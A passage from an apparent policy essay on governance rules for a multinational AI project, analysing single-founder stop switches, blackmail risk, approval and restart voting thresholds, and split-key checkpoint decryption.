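A switch that one founder can use alone also lets that founder make threats. If the project had a million chips, and an hour of computing on each was worth $2, a day's stop would waste $48 million. In Forethought's plan, the eight smaller founders share 15 percent of the investment, or a little under 2 percent each. One of them could threaten a 30-day stop that would cost the project $1.44 billion, while its own share of the loss would be only about $27 million. It might demand cheaper access to the AI or a contract for a domestic company.

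Requiring a second founder makes such threats much harder, because the first has to find an accomplice and share the gains. It also makes a host's pressure more effective, as the earlier figures show. The founders could compromise by making the number of founders required depend on the length of the stop. Each founder acting alone could stop the machines for 24 hours, once a year. Two founders could extend the stop to three days, and four could extend it further.

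Under this rule, all nine founders acting separately could waste at most nine days a year. One founder's threat would be worth no more than $48 million, which is unpleasant but hardly enough to win a large concession. In a real emergency, a founder could act within minutes and would then have a day to persuade one other government.

Petropoulos and colleagues would let the institution expel a member for deliberately obstructing its mission. This would discourage blackmail, but a founder that stopped a training run on honest suspicion might face the same charge. The treaty should protect a founder that gives its evidence within a day, even if the evidence proves wrong. A founder that gave none could lose its right to order a stop alone for the following year, which seems a sufficient penalty.

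Hold-up can also happen before a training run begins. Under the "multiparty control" in Belfield's chip treaty, the chips would run a job only after every party had approved it. If each of nine founders independently approved a harmless run 95 percent of the time, all nine would approve only 63 percent of them. If six approvals were enough, more than 99.9 percent would go ahead. Unanimity could be worth the delay for a run that might produce superintelligence, but for routine work it would let the most reluctant government control the timetable.

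### Voting to restart

A shared project also needs a rule for restarting the machines. If they restart automatically after three days, the danger may not have passed. If they stay off until the founders vote, an unrelated quarrel could keep them off for months after a false alarm.

With split keys, six of the nine founders must supply their shares before anyone can decrypt the checkpoint, so any four can keep the project off regardless of what the treaty requires. The treaty should use the same numbers, which is why the graded rule above lets four founders extend a stop. If the treaty required five, four founders could lose the vote and still prolong the stop by withholding their shares.

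If an alarm was false and each founder has a 70 percent chance of voting to restart, the chance of getting the six votes needed is only 73 percent. If good evidence raises each founder's chance to 90 percent, the vote succeeds more than 99 percent of the time. The founders should therefore appoint investigators before any emergency and give them access to the logs from the first hour. Otherwise each government will have to rely on its own intelligence service or on the host's account of what happened at its site.

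The host should have no vote on a restart if it is the suspect, but excluding its key share makes a restart easier to block. If the remaining eight founders still need six shares, any three of them can block a restart, compared with four originally. Lowering the requirement to five would bring the number back to four, but engineers cannot simply change the threshold of existing shares. They would need to create a new key for the next checkpoint while enough founders were cooperating, or prepare a second set of shares in advance for the eight founders other than the host. They would have to do the same for each possible host, because nobody can be sure beforehand which government will cause trouble.

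The host can also refuse to turn its machines back on. If the other founders then voted to restart, only the sites on their own territory would run. This gives them a reason to keep enough capacity outside the largest host's territory to continue important work, even if training at those sites is slower.

Voting will not settle every disagreement. If four founders think the model is too dangerous to continue and five think it is safe, the project could stay suspended for years while its chips became obsolete. The treaty should set a deadline, perhaps six months after the stop, when the project ends unless the founders agree otherwise. It would also have to specify who gets the chips and whether all nine governments must watch the destruction of the weights. None of the four proposals appears to have such a rule.
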